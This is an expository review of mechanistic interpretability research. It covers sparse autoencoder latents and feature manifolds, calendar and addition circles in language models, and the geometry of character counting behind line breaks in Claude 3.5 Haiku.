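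### Many latents for each shape in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations for nine concepts, mostly with prompts that varied one value, such as a person's age or the temperature outside. In PCA plots, ages and temperatures formed lines, weekdays a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-like surface. Moving activations along some of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly.

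They trained 25 SAEs on this layer, with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The designs were L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets also give useful reconstructions. They analysed only the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues again selected latents one at a time. Averaged over concepts and designs, the variance explained kept rising as latents were added and levelled off only well beyond the dimension of the shape, so no compact group of latents had captured the shapes. They describe this as dilution, in which there are often about ten times as many latents as dimensions.

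Part of this excess arises because latents can't be negative, so even an ideal SAE may need up to twice as many latents as dimensions. Capture is also harder to measure in Llama than in the synthetic data, because nobody knows which part of an activation belongs to the concept. For example, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day, and some of the selected latents could respond to that. These effects could account for a few extra latents per shape, but probably not for a tenfold excess.

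The average also doesn't show differences between designs. For the weekday features, latents in all the SAEs were selective for particular days, but the borders between their regions tended to follow angles in TopK SAEs and were closer to straight cuts through the space in L1 SAEs.

### Tuning curves for years

A tuning curve, a term from neuroscience, shows how a latent's value changes with the value of a concept. Some neurons in a rat's brain are active only when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, and many such neurons together represent its position. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for the ten most important latents in each SAE, using 199 prompts that each named a different year.

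Many latents responded to a limited range of years. Their activations rose and fell smoothly across that range, which partly overlapped with the ranges of neighbouring latents. Most SAEs also had latents for the last digit of the year and latents for the decade. For 1987, one latent might indicate a year ending in 7 and another the 1980s.

Bhalla and colleagues take these curves as evidence that SAEs tile the years with localised detectors. That describes the decade latents well, but a latent for the last digit is active at about twenty separate places along the curve. Together, the decade and digit latents work more like two coordinates. If all years are equally common, the digit is independent of the decade, and a feature that consisted only of these two parts would be separable under the definition of Engels and colleagues. The tuning curves alone don't show whether Llama represents years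 as one irreducible feature or as a sum of simpler ones.

### Regrouping latents by when they are active

Recovering a whole shape requires knowing which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues consider the directions of atoms a poor guide to this, so they use which latents are active on which inputs.

Counting how often two latents are active together doesn't show whether they are directly related. For example, a latent for Monday and a latent for offices may both tend to be active in texts about meetings. They will then often be active together, even if they are unrelated once we account for meetings. A latent that is active almost everywhere will also be active alongside almost every other latent.

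The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, separates direct links from indirect ones. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives every combination of active and inactive latents the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures its direct link with latent j when the states of all other latents are fixed. If J is 0.5, the odds that one latent is active are about 7.4 times as high when the other is active as when it is not, and if J is −0.5, they are lower by the same factor. If J is zero, the two latents are independent, given the others.

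A strong coupling of either sign can indicate that two latents represent the same manifold:

| Regime | Latents active at one point | Size of the whole group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | All of the group | About the manifold's dimension | Positive |
| Shattering | One or a few | Much larger | Negative |
| Dilution | A small, overlapping subset | Much larger | Mixed |

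The main advantage of couplings over similarity and simple correlation is that they can connect the latents for Monday and Thursday even if those latents point in different directions and are never active together, because their coupling is strongly negative. Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by predicting each latent's state from the others. They then group strongly coupled latents and keep a group if a few principal components account for most of its variation. On the synthetic shapes, this worked best with k between about 8 and 16, and the recovered groups reproduced the geometry of all eight types.

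The signs in the table are a less reliable way to diagnose the regime. For example, with four atoms along the axes of a circle's plane, latents for opposite directions are never active together, while latents for perpendicular directions often are. This gives two strongly negative couplings and four positive ones, a mixture that would suggest dilution even though the solution is compact. The theory also predicts clear groups under shattering, but at low k in the synthetic test the groups were weak because several shapes shared latents.

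The interpretation of J also relies on a mathematical result that assumes every combination of active and inactive latents is possible. A TopK SAE never has more than k active latents, so the couplings are at best an approximation for this type of SAE.

### How well the regrouping works

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four simpler measures on manifolds for colours, weekdays and temperature. They took the top three latents for each manifold and checked whether pairs from the same manifold scored higher than pairs from different ones. Cosine similarity and the correlation between latent values failed to separate the manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent is active given that another is) separated them most clearly.

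This is a small test, with nine latents and 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs join latents from the same manifold. It gives no reason to prefer Ising couplings to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to compute. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible couplings.

The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the top three came from the one-at-a-time selection that Bhalla and colleagues used elsewhere, each new atom was chosen to capture what the earlier ones had missed, which favours atoms that point in different directions. Engels and colleagues found weekday rings by cosine similarity in two models, so the measure works for at least some SAEs. It probably works best when many atoms lie close together on a manifold and worst when only a few span it.

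Bhalla and colleagues also ran their method without labels on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. They report that it recovered the known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a structure they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error or imprecision in a scientific context. They call this epistemic uncertainty and present it as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. A separate test would be needed to determine whether Llama uses the structure when it answers questions about uncertain measurements.

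They call the approach a workaround because latents with mixed roles blur the groups. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, also doubts in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, that regrouping trained SAEs is the most efficient method. It says it is developing architectures that find manifolds directly.

### What single latents lose

Bhalla and colleagues use these results to defend SAEs against some common criticisms. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must together preserve the geometry, however they divide it up. They argue that poor labels, unreliable steering and unstable latents may come from interpreting each latent on its own.

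This defence of SAEs is sound as far as reconstruction goes. But the SAEs analysed left between 4% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance could come from the shapes. Under this defence, SAEs also lose much of their original appeal, which was that a person could read off a model's concepts one latent at a time.

The problem is clearest in the latents' labels. Goodfire gives the example of two latents on Llama's temperature curve, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other for extreme heat and its effects. Both labels may be accurate, but neither indicates that the latents belong to one ordered scale. Someone reading a list of labels would find several weather topics and might never learn that the model represents temperature as a quantity.

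Steering with one latent can also move an activation off the manifold. On the weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Adding Tuesday's atom to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Adding three times the atom still doesn't reach Tuesday's angle, and it increases the distance to 3.7. Turning off the Monday latent at the same time would solve the problem in this simple case. Under dilution, one would have to adjust a group of latents together.

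Bhalla and colleagues infer that this explains why steering with single latents is often unreliable. They found that moving along a manifold between average activations changes Llama's outputs smoothly, but they did not compare this with single-latent steering in that experiment. Single-latent steering could also be unreliable for other reasons, such as when a latent combines unrelated concepts.

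### Whether unstable latents share stable subspaces

The argument about stability has more direct evidence. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different latents. If a feature lies in a plane, many sets of atoms can represent it equally well, so we should expect some disagreement even if all the SAEs have found the same plane.

Bhalla and colleagues used optimal transport, which finds the best overall match between two sets of objects, to compare their SAEs. The atoms of different SAEs matched only weakly, as did the latents' values on random text, but the values matched strongly on inputs from a single manifold. The researchers conclude that SAEs match more closely in geometry than in individual latents. Some similarity is expected here because every SAE was reconstructing the same points from the same model.

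Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested stability on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. A latent counted as present in another SAE if that SAE had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

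The unstable atoms differed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned was much the same. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE worked about as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many of the differences come from different choices of atoms within a shared region, as Bhalla and colleagues propose.

But that region's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of that of the full activation space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions in GPT-2, far more than the two dimensions of the plane containing a weekday ring. The automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mostly concerned surface details like parts of words, capital letters and punctuation, and rarely concepts such as dates. Removing these latents had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, and the latents that mattered most were usually stable.

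A circle tiled evenly with four or more atoms would not count as unstable, because the 0.7 threshold is as loose here as in the comparison of SAE sizes. So the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues measured must come mostly from something else, such as uneven tilings or structures with more dimensions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* starts from the opposite idea, that a model has one true set of one-dimensional features and that larger SAEs recover more of them. Besides comparing SAE sizes, it reports that between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of data. For PCA directions, the share was usually 0% and never above 15%. The overlap between SAEs is hard to explain if most latents are arbitrary directions within larger subspaces.

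However, the theory's proof that the true set of atoms is unique does not cover tiled manifolds. The proof requires every small set of atoms to be linearly independent, but any three atoms in a plane are dependent. It therefore doesn't determine which atoms an SAE should learn for a ring, and the matches between SAEs don't show how many of the shared latents are parts of a ring.

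## Whether language models compute with calendar and number circles

GPT-2's activations contain rings for the days of the week and the months, but GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it prompts ending in phrases like "Two days from Monday is", covering each of the seven days and durations of one to seven days. It got 8 of the 49 right, compared with about 7 expected from guessing. A ring in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

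Even when a model gets the answers right, it may use the ring only to tell the days apart. A later layer could pick out each day with its own probe and threshold, look up a number for it and then add the numbers. The model would still need the information in the ring, but no step of the calculation would rotate anything around it. To find out whether a model uses rotation or lookup, researchers have to change the ring and also trace the steps that follow.

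### The weekday and month tasks

The full weekday prompt is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The month version has 144 prompts, one for each combination of a starting month and an offset of one to twelve months. Engels and colleagues counted the model as correct if the right answer had a higher logit than every other day or month.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
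|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

Mistral and Llama both failed when the same problems appeared as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

Mistral and Llama make different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. This suggests that Mistral represents the order of the days and months, but it could do so with either a ring or a line of numbers. Llama's wrong weekdays look more like a preference for certain words, since 18 of the 20 were Tuesday or Thursday.

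### Moving a day around the ring

The intervention changes the activation x at the token for the day, in one layer. Engels and colleagues first reduced these activations to their top five principal components, to avoid overfitting. In that five-dimensional space they fitted a circular probe, a linear map that places each day as close as possible to its corner of a heptagon:

PWx ≈ c(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

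Here α is the number of the day, W maps an activation to its five components, and P maps those to the plane of the ring. To change the day to α′, they replaced x with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( c(α′) − PWx̄ )

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point in the plane back into five components. The new activation has the ring position of day α′ and is average in every other respect. Its ring position is an ideal corner of the heptagon, so nothing in it comes from a real run with the new day.

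Suppose the prompt asks for two days from Monday, and the intervention replaces Monday with Friday on the ring. If later layers read the day from the ring, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues subtracted the logit of the new answer from the logit of the old one, so a negative difference means the new answer now has the higher logit. They averaged this difference over 294 combinations of prompt and new day, and over 1,584 combinations of prompt and new month.

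They also copied the whole activation from a run with the new day to get a rough upper limit on the effect. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, changing only the ring worked almost as well, especially for weekdays. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

The researchers then moved the point to positions where no day lies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre and recorded which day had the highest logit. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. An angle depends on both coordinates, so this is evidence that Mistral uses the two dimensions together. The experiment leaves open whether the angles between days mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the ring behaves more like seven discrete states than a continuous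 circle.

### What averaging out the rest shows

The intervention replaces everything outside the plane with its average, so no other part of the activation at that token still identifies the original day. If the answer changes almost as much as it does when the whole activation is copied, the plane's two coordinates are enough for later layers to determine the day.

This doesn't show that the model normally relies on those two coordinates alone. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest because other components might also encode the day and interfere with the result. Testing whether the ring is necessary would mean removing it and leaving everything else in place.

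Another comparison in the paper suggests that the day is stored outside the ring too. Copying all five principal components from a run with the new day usually had less effect than changing the ring, even though the ring's plane lies inside those five dimensions and so can't contain more information. This is probably because copying the components left the rest of the activation untouched, including traces of the old day. The ring's advantage may therefore come entirely from the averaging.

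The experiment also can't show what later layers do with the ring position, because it changes the day before the model has combined it with the duration. If a later layer looks up a number for each day's position, moving the point from Monday to Friday makes the layer look up Friday's number, and the answer changes exactly as it would if the layer had rotated the point.

### The plane from the sparse autoencoder

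Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle in Mistral by clustering SAE latents, without using the arithmetic prompts. To check that this was the same circle, they projected the activations from the weekday task into the plane of the SAE cluster. The days again formed a circle, and they fitted a second circular probe in that plane.

At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the probe fitted to the task's own principal components. The new answer was thus typically about 7 times as probable as the old one with the SAE plane and about 13 times with the probe. Most of the effect therefore remains when the plane comes from ordinary text instead of the task.

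The SAE plane also worked better in a nearby layer. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the difference was −2.32 for the SAE plane and 0.029, practically no effect, for the probe fitted on the 49 prompts. Engels and colleagues take this as a hint that the SAE found a more robust feature. Another possible explanation is that the other probe picked up details specific to layer 8.

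### Where the answer appears

Patching the outputs of individual layers showed roughly where the models calculate the answer. Attention heads copy the day and the duration to the last token. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, then compute the result there. The answer appears at around layers 20 to 25.

The top principal components at the last token showed no ring of answers. Engels and colleagues therefore used regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone. The remainder in layer 25 of Mistral formed a very clear ring, ordered by the day of the answer.

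They suggest that the late MLPs may use an algorithm like the clock or the pizza, but they did not test this. A model would end up with a ring of answers whether it rotated one day into another or worked out the answer in some other way and then wrote it in the form it uses for days.

### Numbers on several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found circles in language models doing ordinary addition, which has no cycle. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right, respectively.

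They began with GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after its first layer. A Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each possible interval, gave peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. They therefore described each number a by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

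Kantamneni and Tegmark added the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the analysis and partly because people write numbers in base 10. A linear map fitted by regression turns the nine values into an activation. With a single period, the numbers would form a helix, winding around a circle while rising along a line. With four periods, the circles share one rising line, and they call this shape a generalised helix. The period of 2 doesn't give a circle, because its sine is zero for every whole number and its cosine only separates even numbers from odd.

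Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which lies at position 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on the circle of period 5, 7 on the circle of period 10 and 17 on the circle of period 100. As in the modular-addition networks, some circles separate numbers that are close together on others. The circle of period 2 separates 17 from 16 and 18, which are only 3.6 degrees away from it on the circle of period 100.

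To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number's token. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The replacement was either the true activation or an approximation of it. These are the largest effects at any layer in GPT-J:

| Replacement | a + b | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
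|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect, and the circles alone recovered 82%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%.

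Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the helix is necessary for addition. Removing its dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that token. There is therefore causal evidence that the helix is both sufficient and necessary for addition, while the main weekday experiment provides evidence only of sufficiency.

The nine principal components did better than the helix when GPT-J had to multiply, divide, or solve x − a = 0 for x. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore have some structure that the helix leaves out.

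### From two helices to their sum

At the last token of a prompt to add a and b, the activations fit a helix for a + b. In some layers of GPT-J, patching in this nine-value fit had more effect than patching in 27 principal components. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

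GPT-J's errors fit this account. Its wrong answers were exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. An answer that is off by 10 still has the right position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Failing to carry a ten would also produce such errors, but they were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a seemingly simpler alternative to circles by adding numbers along a straight line in GPT-J's activations. The line fitted the model's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Small errors along a line are enough to produce the wrong number, while circles with short periods keep neighbouring numbers far apart.

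"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that the models use the clock algorithm. It suggests that the MLPs carry out the algorithm's defining step, combining the helices through the trigonometric identity for adding angles, but acknowledges that it could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The paper suggests that Llama may use a modified method because its MLPs have gates, which let a neuron multiply two values computed from its input.

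### Calendar questions as base-10 addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The paper's account does not involve rotation around the calendar ring.

The researchers tested the model on questions about weekdays, months and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and on sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. For offsets within one cycle, the model was right 92% of the time on weekdays, 82% on months and 97% on hours.

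The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. This method learns a small subspace where copying the activation from one prompt to another changes the answer in a specified way. For example, the researchers can search for a subspace that carries only the starting month. Copying the activation in that subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

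Each task had separate trained subspaces, of up to 16 dimensions, for the starting point, the offset and the answer. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting point or the offset of a calendar question gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of tests. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the answer began to succeed. This single MLP therefore does much of the calculation.

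The researchers then fitted circular probes in the top five principal components, as Engels and colleagues had done. The ring was visible at the token for the starting day or month in all layers. At the last token, a ring of answers did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18.

This missing ring is weak evidence by itself, because a ring can be present without showing up in the principal components. Engels and colleagues saw the ring of answers in Mistral only after subtracting the effects of the starting day and the duration. Stronger evidence comes from moving activations between tasks.

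### Swapping sums between tasks

If Llama adds months as numbers, the activation for "six months after August" should contain 14 (8 + 6) after layer 18, and it should still represent 14 in an ordinary addition prompt. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested this by copying the answer subspace from month questions into addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit.

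These results are hard to explain with a ring of twelve months. Months 3 and 15 are both March and would lie at the same point on the ring, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompts. The model must therefore have kept the sum it had before subtracting multiples of twelve.

The transfer also worked in the other direction. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into any month question tends to make the answer February. These interventions gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months they were about as accurate as the unmodified model. The researchers had not trained the subspaces to transfer between tasks, so this transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than success within one task.

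The same test shows where some wrong answers come from. Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October". When the researchers copied activations from such failures into addition prompts, the correct sum (30 in this example) appeared in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The paper also cites the model's errors as evidence that the ring has a start and an end. Llama was right on every month question that stayed within the calendar year, but on only 55% of those that passed December. A rotation would work equally well on both kinds. However, much of this gap comes from offsets longer than a year. For wrap-around questions with offsets within one cycle, the reported totals imply that the model was right on about 67% for months, 89% for weekdays and 94% for hours. Llama 3 8B, the earlier version of the model,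 got 77 of 78 such month questions right with the prompt that Engels and colleagues used. The wrap-around errors therefore depend on the task and the prompt or model version, and are weaker evidence about the mechanism than the patching results.

### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Llama's addition mechanism uses number circles rather than calendar circles. Probes were trained on ordinary addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at every period up to 150. They worked best at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and at layer 18 they also revealed circles in the calendar tasks.

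On each circle, the model only has to add remainders. Goodfire illustrates this with 6 + 8. On the circle of period 2, the remainders are 0 and 0, which add up to 0. On the circle of period 5, 1 and 3 make 4. On the circle of period 10, 6 and 8 make 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. Circles with larger periods then distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, researchers traced this calculation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its neurons. They chose every neuron whose output vector kept more than 40% of its length when projected onto the answer subspace for addition. Each neuron's activity repeats with one of the six periods, and each one writes to the circle with the same period. Setting the 28 neurons to zero, or all the other neurons in that MLP, had these effects for offsets within one cycle:

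| Task | Unmodified | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The neurons are clearly important, but accuracy without them is still well above guessing, so other parts of the model also contribute.

In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute their gate from one input, use a second set of weights to compute a value from the other, and multiply the two. In one of these neurons, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second value is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The clock algorithm needs products of this kind, so these neurons are at least a partial counterpart in Llama to the unexplained step in GPT-J. But a neuron that responds to one pair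 of remainders could also be part of a lookup table. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs, which makes the calculation harder to follow.

Changing the circles can also steer the model. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the circles to the positions for 6 should change the answer to June. This worked well on average in all four tasks, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. The results also varied a lot between prompts, and the method largely failed for "three months after January". In a footnote, Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

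The account is least complete for weekdays. When the researchers copied weekday sums into addition prompts, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be related, since counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, which ends in 0. The researchers do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

The weekday circles the researchers found also have periods of only 2, 5 and 10, so they determine only the last digit of the sum. If Monday is 1, the sums 2 and 12 stand for Tuesday and Friday, but both have the same position on each of these circles. The model must use something else as well, perhaps neurons with longer periods. The researchers think they missed some of these neurons, because with only the 28 neurons active, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition involved large numbers.

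### Which causal claims survive

The two calendar results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month at its own token, where the ring identifies it. The base-10 calculation happens later, at the last token. A ring of answers appears after that, which is consistent with the model converting the sum back into a day or month. No study has yet traced how Llama makes this conversion.

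| Model | Task | What the interventions support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weekdays and months | No use of the rings, since it fails the task | Whether it uses them for anything else |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Weekdays and months | A plane at the input token is enough to specify the day or month | Whether the plane is necessary, and how the models calculate the answer |
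| Llama 3.1 8B | Weekdays, months and hours | Base-10 addition in layer 18, with number circles | How it turns the sum into an answer, and how it numbers weekdays |
| GPT-J | Addition | Helices for the inputs and the sum; the input helix is also necessary | How the MLPs combine the helices |
| Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Addition | Similar helices, with a weaker fit for the sum in Llama | Whether the full method is the same as in GPT-J |

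Mistral could still rotate around the calendar ring, because the experiments that found base-10 addition covered only Llama 3.1 8B. A calendar with a fixed start might produce different error rates for answers in the same year and answers in the next, but Mistral's errors don't show this difference. For offsets of seven months, where it made the most mistakes, it got 3 of 5 questions wrong when the answer fell in the same year and 4 of 7 when it fell in the next. These samples are far too small to settle the question. Copying Mistral's activations from month questions into addition prompts would test the question directly.

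## Counting characters along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The calendar and number experiments each left part of the calculation unexplained. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced a feature manifold further, from the attention heads that build it to the prediction that depends on it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, predicts where to end a line of text.

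### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a new line starts when the next word would not fit. A model trained on such text has to predict newline tokens in the right places. But its input is only a sequence of tokens, which doesn't show the margin or how many characters each token contains.

In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the line limit is 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 50, also called", which has 42 characters. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. If the atomic number is 13 instead, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline.

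Whether to break a line depends on the number of characters already in it, the line width and the length of the next word. The prompt doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. In tests on prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted newlines correctly with high probability by the third line at every width.

### Adding up token lengths

The count starts from the token embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer combine the lengths of the tokens in the line. Most of the count comes from five of these heads, each of which gives only a rough estimate.

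For example, one head attends to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line. Tokens average about four characters, so its output there corresponds to a count of about 16. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens, and its output corresponds to a higher count. It also adjusts the estimate up or down if those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

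The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a single ray. Different heads shift attention away from the newline at different points in the line, so the sum of their outputs traces a curve. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads refine this estimate, and 11 heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the activations after these layers predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with Haiku storing the count along either a line or a helix, because a linear probe can also succeed on a helix by reading along its axis.

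Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the counts form a curve that twists like a helix, and in the next three the twisting is more complicated. The curve is one-dimensional, because a single number determines the position along it, but it bends through six dimensions.

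The researchers then removed this six-dimensional subspace from one early layer. Haiku's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only these six dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a newline.

The first test indicates that Haiku needs the subspace for line breaks, and the second indicates that the subspace is enough to control them. The evidence for control is narrower because the second test used a single prompt and required changing two tokens in three layers.

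### Why a line is not enough

Transformers rescale activations before each layer, so a model can't keep counts apart by making their vectors longer and longer. Suppose that all 150 counts have to lie within distance 1 of the centre. On a line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. A circle of radius 1 more than triples this distance. A four-dimensional curve can combine a slow circle with one that turns five times as fast:

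(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2, with θ = 2πn/150 for count n

The table gives the distance between two counts that differ by 1, 15 or 30 characters.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | 1 apart | 15 apart | 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| Two circles | 4 | 0.151 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| A direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

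The two circles separate neighbouring counts 11 times as well as the line. Giving each count its own direction separates them best, but it takes up 150 dimensions that other features could use. It also makes 42 as different from 43 as from 120, so a small counting error would do as much damage as a large one. This matters because Haiku's count is noisy. Probes trained to pick out the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

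Packing many counts into few dimensions brings the vectors for some distant counts close together. In the row for two circles, vectors for counts 30 apart are closer together than vectors for counts 15 apart, because after 30 counts the position on the fast circle is back where it started. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Haiku, which they call "ringing". As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again.

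To explain the pattern, the researchers started with 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and computed the best five-dimensional approximation. The result showed ringing, as did a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled all the others. These models explain why the curve ripples, but not why it occupies six dimensions, because the researchers chose the number of dimensions.

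### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline token, Haiku represents the width of the line that just ended on a curve similar to the one for the current count. Attention heads then compare this width with the current count. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

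Gurnee and colleagues describe a "boundary head", an attention head whose weights "twist" the curve for character count relative to the curve for line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever the width.

A circle is enough to show how this works. Let θᵢ be the angle for a count of i characters and θₖ the angle for a width of k. If the head rotates the count by a small angle ε, the dot product is

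cos(θₖ − θᵢ − ε)

The score is largest when the line width exceeds the character count by a fixed amount. With one dimension, a linear map could only rescale the two numbers, so the score would be proportional to the count times the width. A count of 45 would then score 4,500 in a 100-character line but only 2,250 in a 50-character line, even though the shorter line is nearly full.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One, for example, gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their summed output forms an evenly spaced curve. Two components capture 92% of its variance, probably because the range of values is much smaller than for the full count. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted there would be others. Removing or changing the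 two-dimensional subspace again altered the newline predictions.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two vectors gives a point for each combination, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example, 8 characters remain. Counting the space before each word, "tin" needs 4 characters and "aluminum" needs 9, so they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

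Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. It separated newlines from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word. The researchers did not work out how Haiku handles words that span several tokens or how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

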